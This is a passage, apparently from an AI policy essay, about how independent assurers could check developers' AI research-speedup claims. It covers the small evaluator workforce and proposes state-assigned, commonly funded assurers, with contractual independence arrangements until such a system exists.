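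A state would also need enough qualified people to assign. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety evaluation of advanced AI, and METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. If the state picked at random from such a small group, it could send a biosecurity specialist to check a research speedup claim. Officials would have to match skills to the task. That requires expertise that governments struggle to pay for, and it gives officials a chance to favour or punish particular companies.

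When a speedup triggers a legal limit, the developer has the most to gain from a friendly assurer, so the strongest arrangement is still for the state to assign the assurer and pay it from a common fund. Until a state can run such a system, a developer can give up much of its influence over the assurer by contract. Its independent directors could appoint an assurer for three years, deposit the whole fee with a third party at the start, and guarantee the same access each year whatever the first report concludes.
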